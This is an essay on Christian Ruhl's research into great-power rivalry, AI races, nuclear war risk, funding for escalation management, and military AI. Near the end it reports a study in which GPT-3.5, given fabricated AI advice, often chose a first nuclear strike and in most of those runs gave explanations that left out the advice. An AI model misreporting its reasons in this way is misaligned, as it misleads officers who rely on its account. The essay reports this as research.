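# Christian Ruhl on AI, nuclear war and great-power conflict as global catastrophic risks

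## Ruhl's work and his case for starting with great-power rivalry

Christian Ruhl is a researcher and grantmaker who works on global catastrophic risks, such as a large nuclear war or a pandemic from an engineered virus, which could kill hundreds of millions of people or set back civilization. From November 2021 he worked at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, where he argued that rivalry between great powers, above all the United States, China and Russia, is a common cause of several of these risks. In his view, donors should fund efforts to ease that rivalry as well as defences against particular dangers. In June 2025 he moved to Open Philanthropy, a larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, to work on biosecurity, the effort to prevent and withstand dangerous disease outbreaks.

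### Career and the GCR Fund

According to Founders Pledge, Ruhl graduated from Williams College in 2017 and then took two master's degrees at Cambridge, with dissertations on early modern submarines and Cold War nuclear strategy. In *AMA: Christian Ruhl* (2023), a question-and-answer thread on an online forum about effective charity, he traced his interest in the collapse of civilizations to working on a Maya excavation in Guatemala. Before joining Founders Pledge, he managed a research programme on power, technology and the global order at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank.

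On 26 October 2022 he launched the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, or GCR Fund, with the post *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. The fund pools donations and makes grants on great-power war, nuclear war, AI, biological catastrophe and threats from new technologies. In the announcement Ruhl gave special weight to international stability because he thought it shaped several of the largest risks. He also wanted the fund to suit both longtermists, who put great weight on the fate of future generations, and donors who simply want to prevent mass death in their own time. One of his examples was an agreement between states on incidents involving autonomous military systems. Such an agreement might make relations between armed forces more stable now and later give governments a starting point for rules on much more powerful AI.

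Accounts differ on when he stopped running the fund. Coefficient Giving's page *Christian Ruhl* dates his arrival there to June 2025 and lists Founders Pledge as a previous employer. Open Philanthropy's staff page gives his first title there as Senior Program Associate, and he is now Associate Program Officer for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Founders Pledge still has an old profile online that presents him as the fund's lead, and its *2025 Impact Report* on the fund calls him "co-Fund lead for 2025 & part of 2026". He may have kept some part in the fund for a few months after changing jobs. His present employer is the better source for his current role.

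Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's head of research, now appears to lead the programme, though the charity's pages conflict. In January 2026 it introduced Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist by training and former US diplomat, as the new lead in *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*, which its *Latest news* page dates to the 27th. Prescott's profile on the charity's site still carries that title, but by September 2026 the team list on the *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* page had Lerner as Program Lead and no longer included Prescott. The emphasis on rivalry outlasted Ruhl. In *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, its review of 2025, Founders Pledge reported that it had kept the programme's focus on defusing competition between the great powers.

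### Rivalry as a root driver of risk

A great power is a state with the wealth, global interests and military strength to fight a war with worldwide consequences. Russia has a much smaller economy than China or the United States, but it still qualifies because of its nuclear arsenal and its willingness to use force abroad.

Founders Pledge has produced two similarly titled studies of great powers. The first, Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict report*, estimates the likelihood of war and examines how a war could end in catastrophe. The second, *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, covers how rivalry affects technology even in peacetime. Its published introduction names no author, but Ruhl said in the AMA that he was writing the report with Clare. Founders Pledge published it jointly with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

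Clare put the chance of a major war in the next hundred years at about one in three, defining "major" as the scale of the Second World War or worse. He reached the figure by weighing three models. The first uses the modern record of roughly two major wars a century. The second assumes that a war of some size breaks out every two years or so and that death tolls follow a Pareto distribution, in which most wars are small and a very few are thousands of times deadlier than the average. The third assumes that the risk has been considerably lower since 1945 than before. The result depends heavily on the weights, which were Clare's own judgement. If major wars occur at random at a rate of two a century, the chance of at least one in a hundred years is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. To reach an estimate near 33%, Clare can have given the first model at most about two-fifths of the weight, even if the other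 two put the risk at zero.

For Clare, conflict between great powers is a *risk factor*: it raises the chance of many other disasters, somewhat as smoking raises the chance of several diseases. He traced five routes from tension to catastrophe:

- a failure to cooperate against some shared danger
- a technological disaster
- nuclear war
- a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove
- a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the next shock

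In his model, which again rests on subjective estimates, most of the long-term risk came from failed cooperation and emerging technologies such as advanced AI, neither of which requires a missile launch.

That result leads directly to the work with Ruhl, in which the two writers take up the claim that most of the risk humanity faces lies in scenarios of hot or cold war between great powers, citing William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). They argue that strategic competition has historically sped up the arrival of transformative technologies and sometimes caused it. It also pushes governments to race for military superiority, grow paranoid about their rivals' intentions, and build secretive bureaucracies. Founders Pledge counts seven consequences, which fall under a higher risk of war, a higher risk of accidents, and the spread of dangerous technologies.

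Great-power rivalry can feed several dangers at once. A government afraid of coming second has a reason to field a system before its engineers know how it fails. The result may be an accident in peacetime or a malfunction during a crisis, and once the technology exists, others can steal or copy it. Secrecy keeps news of faults from outsiders who could help fix them. It also leaves the rival to guess what is going on, usually pessimistically. The standard example is the American fear of a Soviet "missile gap" in the late 1950s. Satellite photographs in 1961 revealed only a handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles.

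Political scientists call the underlying spiral the security dilemma. Each state's defensive steps look threatening to its rival, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. For example, China might add missiles because it fears that American defences could weaken its ability to retaliate. American planners might then suspect preparations for an attack and order more weapons, which would confirm China's original fear even though neither side wants a war. Ruhl discussed the idea for about twelve minutes in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Christian Ruhl on Preventing World War III*.

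Two game-theoretic studies support, with some conditions, the claim that rivals cut corners. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing to use a powerful military technology. Each state must trade safety against its performance in the race, and a failure could bring disaster on everyone. Races were usually more dangerous when they were more decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly increased the chance of winning. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the outcome depends on how hostile the competitors are and how far apart they are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, but a laggard close behind a bitter enemy takes the risk.

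These results describe idealized states, and nobody has tested them against the record of real weapons programmes in enough detail to quantify them. They still help Ruhl's case in one respect, because if moderate hostility is enough to restrain the laggard, a donor could reduce the danger somewhat by making the rivalry between Washington and Beijing less bitter, without having to end it. They also support Ruhl and Clare's own caution that the size of these effects is uncertain, as is the direction of some of them.

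### The race for advanced AI

Ruhl applied the argument to AI in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He said that the international system might well pull states towards treating AI as a race, and so deploying unsafe technology too early. He also said that AI could make the world safer, and that nobody should be too alarmist about it.

The prospect soon became more concrete. In November 2024 a report to the US Congress recommended racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, followed in January 2025. In Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, Ruhl named "the specter of an AI Manhattan Project" among the risks that the GCR Fund was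 meant to help people navigate. The charity worried that nationalized AI projects could produce catastrophically unsafe systems. Such a project would combine haste with secrecy, and its existence would give China a reason to start one too. The fund supported work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, partly to build safety into large public-private AI programmes. That precaution would still have some value if the government went ahead anyway.

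He did not think that racing is always a mistake. He and Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other man-made dangers. Their examples included the supposed AI race between the United States and China. They warned against "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a buildup "poorly matched to its security environment". They granted that China's and Russia's governments pose real threats, but criticized officials who accept a claim of enemy superiority without examining it. They received the magazine's Leonard M. Rieser Award for the article in December 2022.

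Yet when Belfield wrote separately about the atomic scientists' mistaken fears, Ruhl objected that the post didn't consider the possibility that the fears had been correct, in which case a murderous totalitarian regime might have got the bomb first. He thought the scientists and the American leadership were right to build it given what they knew at the time, and he suspected that the criticism relied on hindsight. But he agreed that officials may trust information too much simply because it is secret.

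His warning about an AI Manhattan Project is therefore weaker than a rule against racing. By the reasoning he used for the 1940s, good evidence that a hostile government was about to gain a decisive AI system would count in favour of a crash programme. The case against one has to rest either on doubt about that evidence or on the danger the technology poses to whoever builds it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) make the second argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence must believe it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the same belief implies the race is extremely dangerous. A rival that cares about survival would also believe it and might go to war to stop the project, and a system that powerful might also escape its makers' control or undermine liberal democracy at home.

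Specialists disagree about whether speed is the problem. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House, the think tank where Ruhl used to work, Miles Brundage blames rapid development for corner-cutting that could end in accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that much of the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when no state knows how far its rivals have got and all of them may miscalculate. On that view, a faster arrival could make relations more stable. Kreps shares Ruhl's concern about misperception, but he would find the policy she arrives at hard to accept, since haste is one of the effects of rivalry that he feared. Contact between the rivals seems to have merit under either account, because it might reduce the guesswork without speeding up development.

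### Can donors change a root cause?

A cause that contributes to many risks is worth working on only if someone can reduce it. As an invented example, if three catastrophes each had a 1% chance of happening this century and rivalry accounted for half of each risk, rivalry would be responsible for 1.5 percentage points of risk, compared with 1 point for any single catastrophe. A donor who could reduce either by the same fraction should choose rivalry, but that advantage disappears if rivalry is at least 1.5 times as hard to reduce.

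Ruhl and Clare called tractability, the ease of making progress, "the biggest concern" in their own list of findings, because states have strong incentives to compete and people inside those states benefit from encouraging them. They replied that geopolitics as a whole may be intractable but specific parts of it are not, and suggested better threat assessment, measures against proliferation, and research on the safety culture of government bureaucracies. This is a sensible reply, but a donor who funds a better safety culture in one ministry addresses only one symptom of rivalry, and can no longer claim credit for reducing everything that rivalry causes. Ruhl also told 80,000 Hours that good ideas can reach the top in the United States because it has a lively civil society and a fairly responsive government, but that is little reason to think the same of Beijing or Moscow.

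David Manheim, who works on similar problems, raised a related difficulty with Ruhl in the AMA. Research has to win attention or funding for advocacy, the advocacy has to persuade policymakers, and the policy change has to reduce the risk. If each step had an even chance, all three would succeed one time in eight, and nobody could observe most of the steps well enough to check. The forum essay *Great Power Conflict* points out that the long-run consequences of such a conflict are also hard to evaluate, since they depend on what happens to technology and AI safety afterwards.

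"Definitely difficult," Ruhl answered. He thought the most promising approach was to keep refining what Founders Pledge calls impact multipliers, features of a problem that make some donations several times more effective than others. Suppose one kind of work addresses three times as much expected harm as the alternative, and other donors have neglected it so much that each extra dollar achieves four times as much. If the two features are independent, a donation to that work does twelve times as much good. Ruhl added that ambitious global health projects face the same uncertainty.

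Multipliers of this kind can rank options, and Ruhl said elsewhere in the thread that evaluations of catastrophic risk should probably be framed in relative terms. But they cannot establish that the best option achieves anything, which was at least partly what Manheim was asking, because an option twelve times as effective as one that achieves nothing also achieves nothing. Ruhl thought he had found large multipliers together in nuclear war. The biggest wars would do by far the most damage, and almost no donor was paying for ways to stop a small one from growing. He described this combination to 80,000 Hours as a "philanthropic jackpot".

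## Nuclear war: why size matters and what to fund after first use

Ruhl explained the reasoning behind that phrase in two studies for Founders Pledge. *Philanthropy to the right of boom* (2023) is a short analysis of where nuclear donors put their money. He then included most of it in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (July 2023), a long guide for philanthropists that covers topics from the odds of a war to the grants he would make.

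### How likely is a nuclear war?

The only nuclear attacks have been the two on Japan in 1945, so nobody can test a theory of deterrence or escalation against a series of cases. Ruhl began with a figure from Luisa Rodriguez, who later interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. She had averaged several published estimates to get a 1.1% chance of nuclear war per year, and a 0.38% chance of one between the United States and Russia.

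Ruhl added more estimates and used a different average, the geometric mean of odds, which gave 0.986%. To calculate it, one turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. A single high estimate raises this average less than it raises the ordinary one. For example, estimates of 0.1% and 10% have an ordinary average of 5.05% but a geometric mean of odds of about 1.04%.

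The 1.1% and 0.986% estimates share many inputs, so their closeness is only weak evidence that they are right. Ruhl also admitted that some inputs cover any use of a nuclear weapon, while others cover only a war that kills at least a million people. He thought it more honest to give a range, and took one from Martin Hellman, an engineer who has written on nuclear risk since the Cold War. Hellman put the yearly chance at around 1%, with bounds of 0.1% and 10%. At 10% a year, the world would have had about one chance in a thousand of getting through the 66 years he considered. At 0.1%, present policies could continue for a thousand years, through perhaps fifteen crises like the one over Cuba in 1962, before a war became likely, which Hellman also found implausible. Over a century, his bounds imply anything from a one-in-ten chance of war to near certainty.

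Donors also do not know which measures help. Ruhl worried that even disarmament might do harm, because states without nuclear weapons might turn to biological ones. Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen pathogen could spread around the world. He therefore put little trust in absolute estimates and looked for impact multipliers, beginning with the size of the war.

### Why the largest wars dominate

Suppose that a nuclear terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out nuclear war would kill a billion. Ruhl reasoned that working to prevent the war is 10,000 times as effective as working to prevent the attack, other things being equal, though he acknowledged that they are not. If the attack were 10,000 times as likely as the war, the two would cause the same number of expected deaths, and the choice would depend on which was easier to prevent.

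He also argued that harm is superlinear, meaning it grows faster than the size of the war. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people. If deaths rose in proportion, a hundred such bombs would kill 7 to 14 million. But a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred bombs of that size would kill 27 million people directly and could starve more than 250 million others.

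The starvation would come from nuclear winter, a cooling of the climate caused by soot from burning cities that rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight. Researchers disagree sharply about how bad it would be. Founders Pledge's guide includes two studies of that hundred-bomb war. Robock and colleagues calculated in 2007 that the planet would cool by 1.25°C, with effects lasting up to a decade or more. Reisner and colleagues, working with US national laboratories, found in 2018 that it would cool by at most half a degree, mostly near the poles, for less than five years.

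Much of the disagreement is about how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which depends on the fuel on the ground, the weather and the targets. Striking missile silos in a desert would produce far less smoke than striking a city. When Ruhl raised this with Robock and his collaborator Brian Toon, they agreed that targeting was a crucial consideration.

Ruhl replied to sceptics that even if the famine estimates were double the true figure, more than 100 million people might starve. But a sceptic who accepts Reisner's result could cut the estimates by much more than half. With little cooling there might be almost no famine, and the hundred-bomb war would kill about 27 million people, those who die directly. That is still two to four times the proportional figure, though probably because South Asian cities are more crowded than Hiroshima was. Xia's team also assumed that farmers would not switch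 to hardier crops, which raises its famine estimate.

A commenter on the guide's forum copy raised a different doubt, saying that in Xia's results the number of people without food in the second year rises almost linearly with the amount of soot. If so, famine alone doesn't make large wars worse out of proportion to the soot they produce. They would still kill far more people in total. Xia's team estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people.

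The rest of the superlinear argument depends on the collapse of civilization. Ruhl found no nuclear-winter scientist who expected the cold itself to cause human extinction. He relied instead on Belfield, his co-author on arms races, who argued that nobody has ever seen a global industrial society collapse and that the survivors might never recover, or might recover under a totalitarian government. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't provide a curve that anyone could measure. Ruhl also expected the curve to flatten once the combatants had run out of useful targets.

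Ruhl thought the historical evidence was mixed on whether the first bomb would be the decisive step, breaking the taboo against nuclear use and making every later war more likely. Limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing broke down in the world wars. But after Syria used chemical weapons in the 2010s, other states condemned it, the United States and its allies launched limited strikes, and the use of chemical weapons did not spread widely. He concluded that whether a norm survives a violation depends partly on whether anyone punishes the violator.

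### Three large arsenals

For most of the nuclear age, two countries held nearly all the weapons. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that China had gone from roughly 220 warheads in 2020 to about 500, and was projected to have 1,000 by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. American commanders call the result a "three-body problem", after the physics problem of predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity.

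The difficulty is maintaining strategic stability, in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or build up its arsenal quickly. A force large enough to deter Russia may be too small to deter Russia and China acting together. Building enough to deter both would feed the security dilemma by giving each of them a reason to build more. Ruhl noted that a third power could also have a calming effect, because whoever attacks first has to worry about the power still standing, as in a three-way gunfight.

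His top recommendation was a multi-year research programme on this problem. He thought $250,000 to $500,000 a year would pay for a good project at one institution, but that $1 million to $10 million a year, spread over several institutions, could change the field. He wanted some of the money to go to hawkish and conservative think tanks, since a future Republican administration would be more likely to listen to them.

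Arms control has weakened since then. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. Ruhl had cited an estimate by the Federation of American Scientists that, without the treaty, both countries could double their deployed warheads very rapidly. Neither has to do so, but each now has less assurance about the other's forces.

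### Planning for the failure of deterrence

If large wars do most of the damage and nobody knows which measures work, a donor can still avoid relying on a single measure. Ruhl borrowed the idea of *robust diversification* from his colleagues' work on climate change. It means combining strategies that fail under different conditions and prioritizing those that still help in the worst cases. Arms control and plans for stopping a nuclear war complement each other, since the plans matter most if arms control has failed.

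He sorted the options by whether they act before or after the first use of a nuclear weapon, "left of boom" or "right of boom". This is a shortened version of his list:

| Left of boom | Right of boom |
|---|---|
| Deterring a first attack | Deterring further escalation |
| Limiting and ending a conventional war | Limiting and ending a nuclear war |
| Non-proliferation, disarmament and some arms control | Civil defence, including food stockpiles |
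| Norms against nuclear use | Research on nuclear winter and how to lessen it |
| Peace activism | Hotlines, missile defence and plans for post-war politics |

The line between preventing nuclear use and limiting the damage afterward is blurred, since deterrence falls on both sides. Ruhl saw the central task after first use as escalation management, which means keeping a conflict that has begun from growing in scale or violence. He also wanted studies of whether different targets, yields or detonation heights could reduce soot while still deterring an enemy. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared such measures to seatbelts and airbags, which people install even though traffic lights help prevent crashes.

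### One dollar in thirty

Ruhl estimated how much donors spent on each side by going through every grant under "Nuclear Issues" in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation grants. He marked any that might plausibly count as right of boom and checked the result against other funders' records. Right-of-boom work had received at most one-thirtieth of the money. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told him he would be surprised if the share were that high.

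Founders Pledge's appendix lists nineteen entries, worth about $16.7 million. Roughly three-quarters of the money went to research on the climate effects of nuclear war or on feeding survivors. Only one entry, a $400,000 grant to George Washington University in 2017, has escalation control as its stated purpose. Some of the doubtful grants may have touched on it, but the work Ruhl cared about most was apparently far more neglected than the one-thirtieth figure suggests.

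Ruhl acknowledged the count's limits. He judged grants by brief descriptions, and the database may miss funders outside the United States. At least one $500,000 grant seems to appear twice. More important, he left out governments. US Strategic Command, which would fight a nuclear war, plans for what happens after deterrence fails, but he couldn't put a figure on that work because of secrecy. He believed only pockets of the government took such planning seriously, and Acton added that military planners tend to ask how to win.

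A calculation with invented numbers, which is not Ruhl's, shows how much neglect can strengthen the case for funding work "right of boom", after first use. It assumes logarithmic returns, so every doubling of a budget does the same amount of good. If spending S does k × ln S of good, an extra dollar does k/S, where k combines how much the problem matters with how well it responds to money. Suppose a field spends $29 million a year left of boom, before first use, and $1 million right of it. If the stakes are equal, an extra dollar does more good on the right unless the work there is more than 29 times less tractable. For a $1 million grant, which would double the smaller budget, the threshold falls to about 20.

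Government spending can change the comparison a great deal. If agencies do useful work worth another $30 million left of boom and $10 million right of boom, the ratio becomes 59 to 11, and right-of-boom work loses its advantage once it is about five times less tractable than left-of-boom work. Ruhl's count is therefore a good reason for donors to look into the area, but it does not show how large the advantage is.

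Ruhl suspected that donors avoid the subject mostly for bad reasons, though some of their reasons could be good. Acton told him that people on the left fear that if nuclear war seems controllable, others will use that to argue for new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove, the mad strategist in Stanley Kubrick's film. Some donors regard disarmament as an end in itself.

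### The break-even calculation

In an appendix to *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), Ruhl made an absolute estimate of cost-effectiveness anyway. He used Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, for the yearly probability of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and assumed a world population of 9 billion. He also assumed that doubling the $32.1 million that donors spent on nuclear security in 2021 would reduce the risk by 1%. Dividing the cost by the expected lives saved gave about $1,550 per life, compared with the $3,845 he assumed for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.

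The 1% is a guess, and Ruhl wrote that the whole calculation depended on it. He also worked backwards to find the reduction needed to match cash transfers to the world's poorest people. Bed nets are a stricter test. By the same arithmetic, the extra $32.1 million would have to reduce the risk by about 0.4% to match them, a change too small for anyone to detect. The estimate also covers nuclear philanthropy as a whole, so it doesn't specifically support work right of boom.

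His best historical example is research that the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation funded in the early 1990s, which helped bring about a US programme to secure and destroy former Soviet weapons. Ruhl put the philanthropic cost at up to $10 million and the government spending that followed at more than $5 billion. If the donors deserve a tenth of the credit, each dollar they gave led to about $50 of public spending. This was a remarkable success, but he chose the example because it succeeded, and the programme prevented danger before any weapon had gone off.

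### Objections to work after first use

One objection to funding work on what happens after first use is that escalation may be impossible to control once a nuclear weapon has exploded. Ruhl replied that nobody knows, and that if research found limited wars almost never stay limited, donors would at least learn to put their money elsewhere. In the forum discussion of *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, a commenter pointed out that the objection holds even if all-out war isn't inevitable, as long as donors can't affect the outcome. The commenter's reason was that a few leaders under great pressure make the decisions in wartime. Ruhl conceded that this was "probably the biggest issue here", but expected to find easy gains because so few people had looked.

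It takes two sides to limit a nuclear war, and the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel have found that Chinese experts doubt anyone could control escalation after first use. Ruhl treated their finding as a reason to study Chinese views more closely. The same doubt may also make Chinese leaders less willing to use even one nuclear weapon. If it does, persuading them that a nuclear war can stay limited would risk making them more willing to start one.

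This leads to the fear that planning could make nuclear war seem winnable, and therefore more likely. If a measure cuts the damage of a war by 20%, it lowers the expected damage as long as it raises the chance of war by less than 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Ruhl argued that accidents, malfunctions and drunken leaders can start a war however terrible war looks. He also doubted that leaders weigh death tolls so precisely, and offered to bet that players in a war game would barely respond to the difference between 100 million and 200 million American deaths.

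His answer is persuasive for targeting plans that would produce less soot. Few leaders seem to think about nuclear winter, so such plans would do little to tempt them into war. His answer is weak for shelters and evacuation plans that protect a country's own citizens. Ruhl himself suggested that a threat may be more credible if carrying it out would not destroy the country that makes it, and a government that finds its own threats credible may be more willing to act on them.

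Past spending may also be a poor measure of neglect, because governments would spend heavily on the response if a great war broke out. A commenter on Founders Pledge's guide supposed a 0.1% yearly chance of such a war and $1 trillion of spending afterwards, or an expected $1 billion a year. Even if a dollar spent before the war were worth thirty spent after it, the later spending would be equivalent to about $33 million a year beforehand, roughly as much as donors spend on prevention.

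Ruhl answered that a nuclear war might be over before any money arrived, that it could wipe out donors' own investments, and that new foods and policies take years to develop. His colleague Johannes Ackva thought a dollar spent before a war was probably worth thousands spent afterwards, and that some things, such as a hotline between the warring capitals, could not be bought afterwards at all. At a ratio of a thousand to one, the expected response would add the equivalent of $1 million a year to the right-of-boom side in the invented example. That would double its budget and halve the threshold, from 29 to about 15. The objection is therefore weaker against escalation management, which has to exist before the war, than against famine relief, some of which could come later.

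### Who pays for it now

Ruhl was writing as the field lost its largest private funder. The MacArthur Foundation had been giving about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that philanthropists spent on nuclear security each year. In 2021 it announced it would leave the field, with final payments in 2023. Ruhl often pointed out that the remaining $32 million or so was about a third of the budget of the film *Oppenheimer*.

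Founders Pledge soon acted on his argument. He told 80,000 Hours that it gave $2.4 million over three years to "Averting Armageddon", a Carnegie Endowment project on how to limit a nuclear war. Acton and Ankit Panda lead the project, and both were among the experts he had interviewed about how neglected the subject was.

In 2025 the GCR Fund gave $400,000, its largest grant of the year, to a one-year project on how to end a nuclear war. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, are working on it. Founders Pledge reported that its staff and Lewis developed the proposal from Ruhl's research. The project covers communication between enemies during a war and "dead hand" systems, which can launch a retaliatory strike after a country's leaders are dead. It combines research with policy advocacy.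 Its success will be hard to show because only a nuclear war could fully test it.

A larger source of money is the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that make grants jointly. It launched with up to $10.2 million in support, including up to $4 million from Carnegie Corporation of New York (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor also joined at the start. The group planned to distribute the money over two years and raise more (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). That is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give.

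The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and in January 2026 Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced that twelve projects would share $5.44 million. The Corporation's wider set of grants, eight of which came from that call, includes simulations for testing ways to de-escalate a nuclear conflict. The Global Challenges Foundation has since joined the Consortium. A second call, which closed on 29 May 2026, offered $50,000 to $1 million per project, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today’s Nuclear Risks* (2026).

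Longview Philanthropy says on its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page that the first round brought in more than $68 million in promising proposals, over twelve times what the Consortium awarded. This supports Ruhl's complaint that the field is short of money. It also weakens the case for favouring work on what happens after first use, because good projects to prevent first use are probably going without money too.

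## How military AI could start or widen a war

In May 2022, before he wrote his nuclear guide, Ruhl published *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, a report for donors on technology that could make escalation harder to control. Founders Pledge released it as its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The report also covers software that doesn't fire weapons, such as early-warning systems, which look for signs of an incoming attack, and decision-support systems, which assess a situation and recommend what to do.

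He called these technologies a "threat multiplier" because they could kill people directly and also raise the chance of great-power and nuclear war. He worried about faster decisions, too much trust in machines, accidents in complex systems, and military competition that erodes safety.

The popular image of military AI is the "slaughterbot", a small drone that hunts individual people. Ruhl thought the largest campaign groups concentrated on humanitarian harm such as this, leaving few researchers and little money to study the effects on nuclear stability. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke (2022) also thought combining AI with nuclear weapons was much more dangerous than swarms of autonomous weapons. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions within a few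 years. They thought swarms were unlikely to do that soon, because production limits and costs made them uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction.

UN negotiators have argued for years about what counts as autonomous. Maas and colleagues point out that dozens of countries already have naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a human order, and even a land mine explodes without one. Ruhl considered many existing systems automated rather than truly autonomous, but he didn't think much depended on the distinction. He wanted to know how more autonomy in more systems would affect relations between states. If a president believed a program's false report of a nuclear attack, the program could do far more damage, even with no weapon attached, than the local damage from a ship's gun that fires by mistake.

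### Faster decisions

Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if nobody connected it to nuclear weapons. When armed forces automate ships, sensors and support systems, each change may save only a little time, but together they speed up the whole war. Leaders then have less time to work out what is happening before they decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Drawing on an article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, he imagined a two-week crisis squeezed into two hours. Ruhl feared that in a crisis that fast, nobody would have time to step in as the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov did when he helped prevent the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

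In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) considers AI inside nuclear command and communications systems the most serious long-term danger. Ruhl was less worried about this because many states had said they didn't want AI in those systems, though he added that they might change their minds.

He also accepted that AI could give leaders more time. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a speaker describes how this might happen with early warning, but notes that more people argue the opposite. Whether leaders gain time depends largely on which step gets faster. If software cuts the analysis of a radar signal from ten minutes to two, a president gains eight minutes to think, unless the enemy's missiles also arrive eight minutes sooner.

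Horowitz (2026) argues that governments are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a nuclear attack and allow them to retaliate. A government that fears losing its arsenal in the first few minutes of a war has more reason to automate decisions. If he is right, China's growing arsenal could reduce this danger, though it also complicates deterrence.

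### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. In a nuclear crisis, a program might mistake harmless activity for an attack, and officers might accept its warning even though the underlying data look normal.

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao tested this for an undergraduate thesis. The 113 participants had a minute and 45 seconds for each of five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, and chose whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

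Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated them. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly safe, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a first strike.

| Group | Share who struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
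| AI that had already made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

The percentages match 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The effect is probably real, but the groups are so small that its size is very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the true difference between the first two groups is between about 5 and 41 percentage points.

About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so people may defer to any adviser with a good record, human or AI. Real commanders might be more careful than survey participants and more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under more stress, might have years of good experience with the system, and could face thousands of indicators that nobody has time to check. Tao consulted Ruhl early in the project, so the study isn't an entirely independent test of Ruhl's ideas.

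Tao ran the same survey on two OpenAI language models, ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. With advice from a system that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation left out the AI advice and described the warning data as high-risk. An officer who asked such a model for its reasons could get a misleading answer.

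Rivera and colleagues had already run a war game between several language models in 2024, and Lamparth and colleagues had compared models with human experts in another. According to Tao, large changes to the models' instructions made little or no difference in those studies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, so their launch rates are a poor guide to what a current system would do. The two also behaved differently when given the same data, so armed forces have good reason to test each model separately before relying on it.

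### Accidents between connected systems

Ruhl's third concern was that more complex military systems would have more accidents, and that some would escalate. A program can work well in tests but fail in a war unlike its training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and unanticipated escalation among the main risks of AI weapons.

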